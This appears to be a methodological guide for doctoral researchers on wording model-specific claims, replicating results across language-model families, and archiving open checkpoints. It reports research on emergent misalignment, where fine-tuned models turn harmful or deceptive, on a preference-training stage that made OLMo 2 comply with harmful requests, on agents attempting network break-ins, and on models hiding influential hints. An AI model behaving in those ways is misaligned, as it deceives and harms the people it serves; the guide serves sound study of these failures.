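It's better to run this check just before submission than to wait for a reviewer to ask. In May she would have used Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which reviewers in July would still have considered fairly recent. She could then have kept the rest of the money for the discussion period.

### Wording a claim so that it lasts

The easiest protection is to name the model and the date in the claim. Iacono contrasts a statement that GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68 per cent with a statement that large language models achieve 68 per cent. Only the first stays true as models change. Of the 40 studies in that audit, only seven gave an identifier as precise as a dated snapshot, and only three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor model.

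A sentence needs more care when its claim is likely to date quickly. Iacono expects capability scores, rankings and statements about what AI can't do to age fastest, along with findings about refusals, speed and cost. Patterns of error and their causes may last longer, and effects on people, such as how much students trust a chatbot, often change even more slowly. Nobody has tested this proposed ordering, but it fits the two examples above.

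Gringras and Salahshoor ask most papers to report three things: the exact model version, the kind of capability claim the paper makes, and whether the model's reasoning was on. They estimate that this takes about 500 characters. A student can add what has changed since her experiments. For the break-in study, the note might read:

> We ran all attempts between January and April 2026 on the dated snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning on and the tools listed in the appendix. The 12 per cent is a result for that model and set-up, not an estimate of what current AI systems can do. Stronger models have since appeared. In July 2026 we used GPT-5.6 to repeat 100 attempts on ten networks we had chosen before submission. It succeeded in 35, compared with 12 for Opus 4.5 on the same networks.

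This belongs in the main text, with a short version in the abstract, which is all most readers will see. If the abstract says "AI agents cannot", a dated sentence in the limitations section doesn't correct it.

If the student limits her claim to one model at one date, some reviewers will score the paper lower for excitement, because a result about one old model sounds less important than a result about AI. She can make up for this by contributing something that doesn't depend on the model. If she publishes the 50 networks and the scoring code, other groups can test each new release, and her 12 per cent becomes the first result in a series. If the paper's main result is that attacks fail at a particular step, such as finding a password, later researchers can check whether that step still stops newer models.

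The same wording helps when she turns her papers into a dissertation. A committee reading the break-in chapter in 2029 will know that models have improved and can judge the chapter as a measurement from 2026. She can update the introduction in a few pages without rerunning the experiments.

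## Does the result hold in other model families?

A student who studied only Llama 3 but put "language models" in her title is predicting that her result holds for models she never tested. Her reviewers may not object, but a year later somebody could run the experiment on Qwen and fail to reproduce her result, and by then two more of her chapters may depend on it. Such predictions have held up well in some areas of research and failed badly in others.

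### Similar mechanisms within one family

The most encouraging evidence about mechanisms comes from Pythia. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied circuits, the small parts of a model that account for most of its performance on a particular task. For four simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. They repeated this search at 154 points in the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Small and large models mostly learned a task after reading similar amounts of text. On the task the team studied most closely, the components doing a given job changed during training, but the overall method stayed the same.

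*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) compares models that differ even less. EleutherAI trained some sizes of Pythia several times with different random seeds, which set a model's initial weights. Trott examined nine seeds of each of four sizes, focusing on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each point in a text. Some heads draw almost entirely on the token just before the current one. In all four sizes, these heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their location varied much more, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

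Trott uses this contrast to argue that two mechanisms can be "the same" in five different senses.

| Sense | What has to match | Evidence from Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components do the same job | Tigges and colleagues found the same types of head in models of different sizes |
| Positional | They sit in the same place, such as the middle layers | Weak, because the layer varied with seed and size |
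| Developmental | They appear at the same point in training | Strong, at about two billion tokens |
| Relational | They work with other components in the same way | Trott did not test this |
| Configurational | They occupy the same region of the model's weights or activations | Trott did not test this |

Suppose a student has built a probe on layer 20 of Llama 3 that detects false answers. She needs a functional match to claim that other models also represent falsehood, but a positional match to tell companies to monitor layer 20. Trott's results suggest that she won't get the positional match. She should choose the sense before she tests a second family, because almost any partial match would count as a success in one of the five.

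Tigges and Trott each compared models within one family, Pythia. These models share a design and training data, so a finding from a small one will probably hold at another size or with another seed. Trott chose an easy case deliberately, reasoning that if findings don't carry over between seeds of the same model, they are unlikely to carry over in harder comparisons. Llama and Qwen differ from Pythia in all the ways that Tigges and Trott held constant.

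### What the GPT-2 circuit established

One of the best-known circuits comes from GPT-2 Small. It performs a task called indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers traced the answer through a series of attention heads that ends with "name movers", which attend to the right name and copy it.

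The result shows only how one small model from 2019 completes one kind of sentence. But the original paper describes the types of attention head precisely enough for others to look for them in other models, and Tigges and colleagues did so in Pythia. They found name-mover heads there too, which appeared just before or while the models learned the task.

Copy-suppression heads had opposite effects in the two models. These heads lower the probability of a name that the model already expects and that has appeared in the text. In GPT-2 they suppress "Mary", the right answer, and make the output worse, while in Pythia they suppress "John", which appears twice, and make it better. A student generalizing from GPT-2 would have been right to claim that Pythia copies the answer with name movers, but wrong to claim that it contains heads that work against the right answer on this task.

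The test used just 70 example sentences and compared two old model families trained only to predict text, so it provides little evidence about whether a current chat model identifies Mary in the same way. Still, it shows that a careful study of an old model can give other researchers a list of parts to check.

### Emergent misalignment in open models

Emergent misalignment has appeared in many model families, but its strength varies widely. Betley and colleagues discovered it when GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they found the strongest effects in GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Later work, summarised in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice and similar data.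 In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

Thanks to these replications, a student can still study the effect after OpenAI retires GPT-4o, using a model on her own disk.

The best comparison of sizes comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets, using the same training settings throughout, and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour with about 3,200 questions and tasks. For each behaviour they calculated

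shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A model that went from 20 to 60 per cent would score 0.5, because it got worse by half the possible amount. The table gives the average over all datasets and shows two of the eight behaviours separately.

| Model | Developer | Overall shift | Deception | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | Mistral | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 |
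| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 |
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.320 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Google | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Google | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

A student who worked only on Ministral would have reported a dramatic effect, and one who worked only on Qwen3.8 would have reported none. On Gemma 4, a student who measured deception would have said that the effect carries over, and one who measured hallucination would have said that it doesn't.

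Both extreme results may have other explanations. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained small add-on adapters instead of the full models, and in 48 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers the adapters did not change the part that passes information between tokens. Qwen3.8 may resist emergent misalignment, or the training may have been too weak to cause it.

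Explanations of the effect have carried over less well than the effect itself. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on different harmful datasets develop nearly the same "misalignment direction" in their activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in OLMo. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned instead of less.

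Here the claim about the mechanism failed even though the model stayed the same. A student who had tested the direction in ten model families, but only with medical advice, might have concluded that it was universal.

A more general pattern held up better. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset they tried, using Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models, the fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. The average correlation with distance was −0.73.

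### Random rewards

Research on mathematical reasoning provides the clearest warning against relying on one model family. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem, a program scores the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Many researchers developed such methods on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which have open weights and are good at mathematics.

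Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with useless rewards in place of correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark with correct rewards. It gained 24.1 points when they rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution, and 21.4 when they assigned rewards at random. They repeated the training on eight more models, including six from the Llama and OLMo families. In those two families, the useless rewards nearly always failed to help and often made the models worse.

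Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods that had looked good on Qwen. Both worked on Qwen again but often gave no gain on other families. Their developers had tested them on a family that improves with almost any reward. This problem arose even though their experiments contained no errors and the models they used could still be downloaded.

Testing a second Qwen model would have given them false reassurance, because models from the same family mostly responded alike.

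Shao and colleagues offer an explanation in their revised abstract. As a safeguard, the training algorithm limits how much a token's probability can grow in one update, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token at 60 per cent can therefore rise to 72 per cent, but one at 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent. This favours whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its solutions as computer code, without running it, and it was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it did so and 28 per cent when it didn't. Training on useless rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65 to over 90 per cent. A model without such a helpful habit has less to gain from the same training.

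### How many families a claim needs

Suppose a student measures an effect in n models from each of k families, such as the rise in harmful answers after fine-tuning. Let τ be the standard deviation of the effect between families, and σ the standard deviation between models in the same family. If she picked the families at random, the variance of her average effect is

τ²/k + σ²/(kn),

and the standard error is the square root of that. Here is what six models give her with τ = 0.10 and σ = 0.05.

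| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Six models from one family | 0.102 |
| Two models from each of three families | 0.061 |
| One model from each of six families | 0.046 |

Adding models from the first family hardly helps, because n doesn't appear in the first term. Even a hundred of them would leave a standard error of 0.100.

The student can't estimate τ from a single family, so she would probably calculate her error from the spread within that family, which gives 0.05/√6, or 0.020. That figure is right for a claim about this family but five times too small for a claim about language models in general.

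The figures from Domingues and colleagues suggest that the real spread can be larger. If Qwen3 and Qwen3.8 count as separate families, and Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 do too, then τ is about 0.20 and σ about 0.02. If each developer counts as one family, τ is about 0.17 and σ about 0.11. These are rough estimates, and the σ of 0.02 comes from only two pairs of models. Under either definition, testing two models from each of three families would leave a standard error above 0.10, and the average shift was only 0.23. A student with that design could say that emergent misalignment occurs in several families but not much about its typical size.

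How much results vary between model families also depends on what the student measures. Anthropic compared how models handle conflicts between values in more than 300,000 generated scenarios and found clear patterns by developer for some values but not for others.

Some findings are closer to yes or no, such as whether a model refuses through a single direction. If an effect is present in half of all families, it will appear in all three of three randomly chosen families 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³). Three successes out of three are therefore fairly good evidence that an effect is common, but far from proof that it is universal. At the usual 5 per cent level, they rule out only the possibility that the effect occurs in fewer than about 37 per cent of families.

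The family where the student discovered the effect shouldn't count towards the three, because she would have written about something else if the effect had been absent there. If she has tested only two further families, an effect present in half of all families would appear in both 25 per cent of the time.

### Shared data and shared teachers

The formula assumes that families are independent random draws, but they aren't. Trott points out that the available models exist because of particular research or commercial interests and don't represent all the models somebody could build. Developers also learn from one another and collect much of their training text from the same websites.

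Some of the overlap in training data can be measured. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 80 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and had them complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 65.8 per cent of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 17.8 per cent. On a set of newer problems, both rates were 5 per cent. Qwen had clearly memorised far more, but Llama's training data probably included some of the same problems. If two families give the same result because both were trained on the same web page, the second adds little evidence.

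Distillation makes model families even harder to separate. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training a Llama model on the outputs of its own model, R1. Training with random rewards had made ordinary Llama models worse, but *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that it improved this one. In one version of the experiment, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 training steps before the training became unstable. A student who added a Llama model for comparison could have drawn opposite conclusions depending on which of the two she chose, even though they have the same design.

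A doctoral student may not be able to tell from a name like "Llama-something" whether a model contains Llama's weights or was only trained on Llama's outputs, because Meta's naming rule covers both cases.

If the effects in any two families have a correlation of ρ, then k families provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three families are worth only one and a half. The standard error for two models from each of three families then rises from 0.061 to 0.084. Nobody knows the right ρ for most safety questions, and it probably varies from one to the next. A student can at least avoid the worst cases by reading the developer's description of each model and leaving out any that share a starting model or a teacher. It also makes sense to include OLMo if she can, because she can search its public training data for her own test questions.

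### A staged plan

It is better to develop the experiment on one model family, finalize the protocol, and then run it once on the others. Running every pilot on four families would be slow, and most pilots don't lead to a full experiment.

During development the student can change whatever she likes. She tries different datasets, rewrites her questions and corrects her scoring. All of this fits the experiment to one model, sometimes without her noticing. So before she downloads the next model, she should write down what she will do and what would count as success. For the medical-advice experiment, developed on Qwen3, the protocol might read:

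> We will choose three developers other than Alibaba and test each one's newest open-weight model of 7 to 15 billion parameters as of 1 March. We will train three copies of each model on bad advice and three on good advice, with the settings in the appendix. The effect replicates in a model if the bad-advice copies give at least five percentage points more harmful answers than the good-advice copies, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. If the bad-advice copies have not learned to give bad medical advice, we will report the test as uninformative.

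The rule for choosing models stops her from picking the ones she expects to confirm her result. The last sentence is there in case she gets a result like the one for Qwen3.8, where the effect may be missing only because the training was too weak.

A protocol for a mechanism study should say how to find the relevant part of a model, because a fixed location such as "layer 20" doesn't work in every model. For example, it could say "Train the probe on every layer and use the one that does best on a separate set of questions." It should also specify the prompt format, since Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse at mathematics when given questions in the official chat format.

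The model that judges the answers also has to stay the same, so one with open weights is safer than a closed one that its developer might retire between the two stages. Domingues and colleagues used two judges from different families, one of them open, to limit bias towards one developer's style.

### What the confirmation costs

Training a model with P parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6PD arithmetic operations. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 7,000 examples of 300 tokens each, that is about 10¹⁷ operations, which take about eight minutes on a good research graphics card. Generating 5,000 replies to test the trained copy might take another 15 minutes. With time for loading and mistakes, the student can plan on half an hour per copy.

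| Stage | Copies | Graphics card hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development on one family | 200 | 100 | $300 |
| Confirmation on three families | 18 | 9 | $27 |

The copies and the hourly price are assumptions, but confirmation would still be cheap if they were off severalfold. With models of 70 billion parameters, confirmation would take nearly nine times as long and cost about $240. Scoring may cost more than training, because the confirmation stage produces 90,000 replies, and that many full conversations with GPT-6.2 Sol would cost about $820. A judge that outputs only a number should cost much less.

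The larger burden is on the student's time. She has to get each new family running, adapt the prompts to its format and check that the training works, which might take a week per family. Tracing a circuit by hand, as researchers did in GPT-2, could take months in each new model.

These costs also determine how many models she should take from each family. If adding a family costs F days and each model in it costs M days, the most efficient number per family is about

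(σ/τ) × √(F/M).

With the earlier values of σ and τ, and with eight days per family and two per model, this comes to exactly one model per family. A second size from the same family is worth adding only if it takes very little time or if her claim is about size.

The best time to confirm the result in other model families is before she starts a second chapter that depends on the first. If the effect turns out to be specific to Qwen, she will have lost a few weeks and will have to change a title, whereas learning this after three chapters may mean rethinking the thesis.

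### When a replication fails

A failed replication often has an ordinary explanation, so the student should check the experiment before she attributes the failure to the model family. The format of the training data alone can make a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote harmful training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping its content, and emergent misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

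A test can also miss a real effect by chance. If each of the three tests has an 80 per cent probability of detecting the effect, all three will detect it only 51 per cent of the time, so one failure in three would not be surprising even if every family shares the effect. She should check the confidence interval, which shows whether the effect is absent or merely uncertain.

If the difference is real, the most useful next step is an experiment that separates the possible explanations. Wu and colleagues ran one for the random rewards. Qwen might have memorised the test problems, or it might be so good at mathematics that even noisy training helped. Either would produce gains on MATH-500, so they wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. If Qwen's mathematical ability explained the gains, random rewards should have helped on these problems too, but only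 correct rewards gave a reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation with evidence from inside the models.

Chen and colleagues argue that a model benefits if it already solves most of the training problems, whatever its family. They point to the distilled Llama, which gained from random rewards, and to a smaller Qwen maths model, which did not make similar gains. When they switched off the safeguard that Shao and colleagues blame, Qwen often still improved. But the Llama that DeepSeek started from and the distilled model's teacher both show signs of having memorised MATH-500, so the distilled Llama is not a clean counterexample to Wu's account. The gains may depend on how strong a model is or on whether it has seen the test, and either could look like a difference between Qwen and Llama.

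The student doesn't have to resolve such a dispute to finish her thesis. She can report that the effect appeared in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3, give the figures for all of them, and offer her best explanation as a guess. But she can't leave out the failures. If an effect is present in half of all families and she tests five, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding at least three that show it. If she reported only those three, it would look as if she had chosen three families in advance and found the effect in all of them, which has only a 12.5 per cent chance of happening.

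A result that fails to hold in other families can also make a better paper than one that holds. *Spurious Rewards* mainly reports that training with meaningless rewards works in one family and not in others, and the website of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, lists it among the conference's papers. The study also suggests an easy control for researchers proposing a training method, which is to run it with meaningless rewards as well and be suspicious if the model still improves.

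### The case for studying one model deeply

One model is enough to show that something can happen. The GPT-4o result showed that training a model on a narrow task can change more than how it does that task, so it was unsafe for a company to assume otherwise. Later replications showed how common the problem was, but the warning didn't depend on them. A student with this kind of finding should spend her time checking that the effect is real in the model she studied.

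A claim about one model can also matter in itself. If hundreds of millions of people use a system, whether it hides its reasoning matters even if no other system does the same. Trott considers the objection that research on mechanisms should describe individual models, not seek general laws. He accepts that generality would then not be a concern, but replies that most researchers in the field seem to want general laws. He also quotes an earlier argument that without such laws, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. That hope seems even less realistic now that closed models often last less than a year and a half.

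Studying one model in depth can also reveal limits that a broad comparison would miss. Li and colleagues trained the same model on several datasets, which allowed them to find that the misalignment direction failed to carry over between them. The check on the GPT-2 circuit was possible because earlier researchers had spent a long time on one small model and defined its parts well. A student who had run a quick test on six families instead would have known how often each one answered "Mary", but not how it produced that answer.

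The deep study does tie more of her work to one model family. If she spends two years on the circuits of Llama 3, a failed replication sets her back further than it would someone with a week's worth of results. She can limit the damage by testing one central prediction in a second family, even if she can't repeat the whole study there. For the refusal direction, she would repeat the removal test in Qwen3 and leave it to somebody else to work out how Qwen3 computes the direction.

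## Open checkpoints and archived copies

A student who finds a refusal direction in Llama 3 can remove it, measure it and look for it in Qwen3, but she can't find out when it formed or which training text produced it, because Meta didn't publish the checkpoints saved during training or the training text. Model families released with both are among the safest to build a thesis on, provided she keeps her own copies.

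### What checkpoints make possible

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used checkpoints to study whether a model answers questions better when the relevant terms are common in its training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this link appeared only after 65,000 training steps (updates of the weights, each on one batch of text), 45 per cent of the way through training. The final weights alone would have shown the link but not when it appeared.

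A student can also restart training from a checkpoint and change the remaining training data. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7 per cent and the last 21 per cent of some Pythia runs after making most of the pronouns feminine, and the models became less biased on a gender-stereotype benchmark. Everything before the restart was identical, so the pronouns are the obvious explanation. A student couldn't isolate a cause like this by comparing Llama with Qwen, which differ in too many ways.

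Other researchers have done the same with Olmo, the fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 reports that they restarted training from early, middle and late checkpoints and added new facts roughly every 100 steps. They kept the rest of each batch unchanged, which let them trace what the model learned to those facts.

### Pythia and its random seeds

Pythia's eight main sizes run from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. It published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models: the untrained model, ten from steps that double from 1 to 512, and one from every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens. All models trained on the same version of the Pile received the data in the same order, and a script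 reproduces the exact batches, so a student can list the data used to train a model up to any checkpoint.

Very early checkpoints are useful for finding out when a model begins to learn something. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia models begin to learn gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to "Mary", between steps 100 and 1,000. Pythia has four checkpoints in that range. In a family with one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a student could tell only that the learning had begun by the first checkpoint.

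EleutherAI originally published one training run per model size, so a student couldn't tell whether a behaviour always appears at step 20,000 or appeared there once by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues added nine random seeds for each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, for a total of 45 new runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Each seed changes the initial weights and how the text is packed into batches. The main phases of learning came at similar times in nearly all runs. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in error during training.

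The seeds agreed less well on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found a value of about 0.5 at the end of training. If a test has four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so two seeds with a kappa of 0.5 choose the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. A chapter about which questions a small model gets wrong would therefore describe one seed more than it describes Pythia.

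The extra seeds also cover few model sizes that perform well. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares training histories across several families, leaves out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they perform poorly. By that standard, the only size with ten usable seeds is the one with two outliers.

Students of GPT-2 have a partial substitute for the checkpoints OpenAI never published. A Stanford group retrained GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on public text, using five random seeds for each size. Van der Wal and colleagues say that all ten runs have 600 checkpoints, but *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) says that only the small models have them, so a student should check that the medium checkpoints exist before planning a chapter on them. Because she would be studying Stanford's models, she would also have to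 confirm that a circuit found in OpenAI's GPT-2 exists in them.

### Fully open families in late 2026

The strongest Olmo models date from late 2025. Ai2 released Olmo 3 on 20 November and Olmo 3.1 on 12 December, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3*. The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the release as including every intermediate checkpoint, the training text and the code, from the first stage of training to the finished chat and reasoning models.

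On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released a much smaller family, Olmicro. *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as Pythia's approach applied to newer models. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Olmicro's smallest model, with 275 million parameters, scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions, though Ai2 doesn't say whether they were from MMLU.

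Two other fully open releases came out that autumn. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) covers two models that process images as well as text. Apertus has an Apache licence, but a student must accept a use policy before downloading it. Instella's model card specifies the ResearchRAIL licence, according to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), so she should read the terms before publishing a modified version.

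| Family | Sizes | Training text | Checkpoints | Licence | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | The Pile, 300 billion tokens | 154 per model | Apache 2.0 | Largest model near chance on MMLU |
| Olmicro | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.6 to 5.3 trillion tokens | 1,707 in total | See the model page | Largest model about level with SmolLM3 3B |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | About 6 trillion tokens | All stages, including chat training | Apache 2.0 | 86.4 per cent on MMLU (3.1 Think 32B) |
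| Instella-MoE | 16 billion, 2.8 billion active | Published mixtures | Every major stage | ResearchRAIL | Level with or above similar open models, by its developers' tests |
| Apertus 1.5 | Two models | Published datasets | Major stages | Apache 2.0, with a use policy | Earlier 70B version: 70.2 per cent on MMLU |

Choosing a fully open model now means giving up less capability than it did in 2023. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scored 96.2 per cent on a mathematics benchmark against 95.4 for Qwen 3 32B, but 83.3 against 90.2 on a programming benchmark. K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters from the LLM360 project, came within half a point of Qwen 3 on MMLU. These comparisons are a year old, though. Alibaba has since reached Qwen3.8, while Ai2's news page lists no Olmo 4 between August and November 2026. Ai2 did publish new code for training large mixture-of-experts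 models in October, which may mean a bigger Olmo is coming.

A student can't replace a missing checkpoint of a large model by retraining the model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the original Olmo 3 Think 32B took 56 days on 1,024 graphics cards, or $2.75 million at $2 per card per hour. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes only about a day on eight newer cards, or roughly 192 card hours. At an assumed $6 per card per hour, a student could train it again with a second seed for about $1,150.

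Researchers often combine an old family with a newer one. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) uses OLMo 2 7B as its main model, because its authors knew of no better model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints, and then checks the results on Pythia. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses Pythia as its main model and checks the results on a newer family. It appeared in October 2026, three and a half years after Pythia's release, a period more than twice as long as GPT-5's service life.

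### A question a student could still answer in 2030

OLMo 2 7B had been public for over a year when Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a safety failure to its training data in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*. Ai2 had published a copy of the model after each stage of chat training. One stage, called DPO, uses pairs of answers to train the model to favour the better one. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* explains that after this stage the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused.

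Xiao and Aranguri calculated an activation difference for each test prompt and for each pair of training answers. They ranked the pairs by how closely each pair's difference matched the direction of the test prompts' differences. To check whether the top-ranked pairs caused the failure, they changed the data and retrained the model.

Suppose a student repeats this in 2030 with 400 harmful requests. The copy saved before DPO complies with 20, and the copy saved after DPO complies with 100. She removes the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs and retrains from the earlier copy, and the new model complies with 40. When she instead removes 3,000 random pairs, the retrained model complies with 96. The highest-ranked pairs evidently caused much of the failure, since removing as many random pairs hardly helped. She needs the earlier copy, the pairs and the training code to do this, and she could keep all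 three on her own disk. With only the finished model, she would know that it complied with 100 requests but not why.

She shouldn't count on such a clean result. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes a similar test, at a different stage of Olmo's training, of four kinds of method for finding the responsible examples, including some based on Goodfire's. For broad behaviours, removing the flagged examples often worked worse than removing examples at random. Perhaps a narrow failure comes from a few thousand examples, while a broad tendency comes from small contributions across all the data.

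Open data can also settle disputes. Researchers still disagree about whether memorisation of the test explains why random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues released a set of reinforcement learning problems from which they had removed overlaps with Olmo 3's earlier training text. A student who repeats the random-reward experiment with these problems has far less reason to suspect memorisation. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how a doctoral candidate at Georgia Tech and his co-author used Olmo's training documents to study where a model's social reasoning comes from.

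### What small and old models can't show

Pythia can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, around 1,500 English words. An agent that takes 50 steps to break into a network, at 500 tokens a step, produces 25,000 tokens. Olmicro could process that many, but Ai2 released it as a set of base models, which have not been trained as assistants or agents. A student could train one as an agent herself, but it would probably still fail at nearly every task.

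A model can deceive strategically only if it can pursue a goal and anticipate what someone else will believe. If a student tests 154 checkpoints of a small model and finds no deception, the model probably can't do it. She should first test each checkpoint on the component skills, for instance by asking what a character who missed part of a story would think. Only the checkpoints that pass provide evidence about whether a model that can deceive does so.

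Olmo 3.1 Think 32B is a better candidate for such work because it reasons in text before answering. Still, a behaviour seen only in the largest closed models may not appear in any fully open family. In that case, the student could study a simpler, related behaviour, such as hiding a hint that influenced the answer, but she would have to defend the analogy in her thesis.

### When the training text disappears

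Biderman and colleagues chose the Pile partly because it was "freely and publicly available", but that changed within months. One part of it, Books3, consisted of pirated books, so in 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, used copyright notices to get copies of the Pile removed, though Pythia's weights stayed online.

A student who only runs tests on Pythia's checkpoints is not affected by this. But she needs the training text if she wants to count how often a term occurred before step 65,000 or repeat the pronoun experiment. People have since shared versions of the Pile without the disputed parts, but these differ from what the models were trained on. Van der Wal and colleagues released their shuffled data in 2025 as tokens, which anyone can turn back into text, so these files presumably raise the same copyright question. She should ask her university library before storing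 them.

Newer families may be less exposed. Apertus, for example, publishes a list of its datasets with versions and licences. But copying all the text is rarely practical. At about four bytes per token, the 6 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training mix would fill 24 terabytes. Ai2 also offers a 150-billion-token sample, which would fill about 0.6 terabytes. A student who can't store either should at least keep her term counts and the identifiers of the documents she used.

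*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports 48 training runs of one type with public recipes and results but no public weights, because only the project's 16 Transformer checkpoints were cleared for release. Anyone who wants to examine those 48 models has to train them again.

### Archiving an open-weight model

A student should archive a model the day she decides to use it for a chapter, because a model's default version on Hugging Face can change while its name stays the same, as with an undated API name. Each version has a hash, a code that identifies its exact contents. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) is a good example to copy because it gives download dates and a hash for every checkpoint. Intermediate checkpoints need extra care because Apertus and Pythia keep them in separate branches that an ordinary download leaves out.

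A workable procedure is:

1. Download the exact version and write down its hash and the date.
2. Calculate a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, and store the list separately.
3. Keep the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, along with the configuration files and the template for chat messages. A wrong template can change the results without causing an error.
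4. Save the licence and any use policy as dated files.
5. Save the inference code, the version number of every library, and a container, which packages the code and libraries so that they run together on another machine.
6. Run 100 fixed prompts, and keep the replies and token probabilities.
7. Put a second copy somewhere else and test that it loads.

The sixth step protects against software becoming outdated. A container from 2023 may not support a graphics card sold in 2028, because it lacks the code for the newer hardware. The student would then have to move the model to current libraries and rerun the 100 prompts to check whether it still behaves the same. Tiny differences in the probabilities are normal, but large ones probably mean that a setting or the template has changed. Small models are easier to recover, since she can run one like Pythia 160M on an ordinary processor.

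Links also go out of date. The code for *Physics of Language Models* started in one online repository and is now maintained in another, so a thesis that cites only the first would send readers to an old version.

The table assumes 16 bits per parameter and one copy stored for five years at two cents per gigabyte per month.

| What the student keeps | Size | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 14 GB | $17 |
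| One 70B model | 140 GB | $168 |
| 32 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B | 442 GB | $530 |
| All 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B | 2,125 GB | $2,550 |

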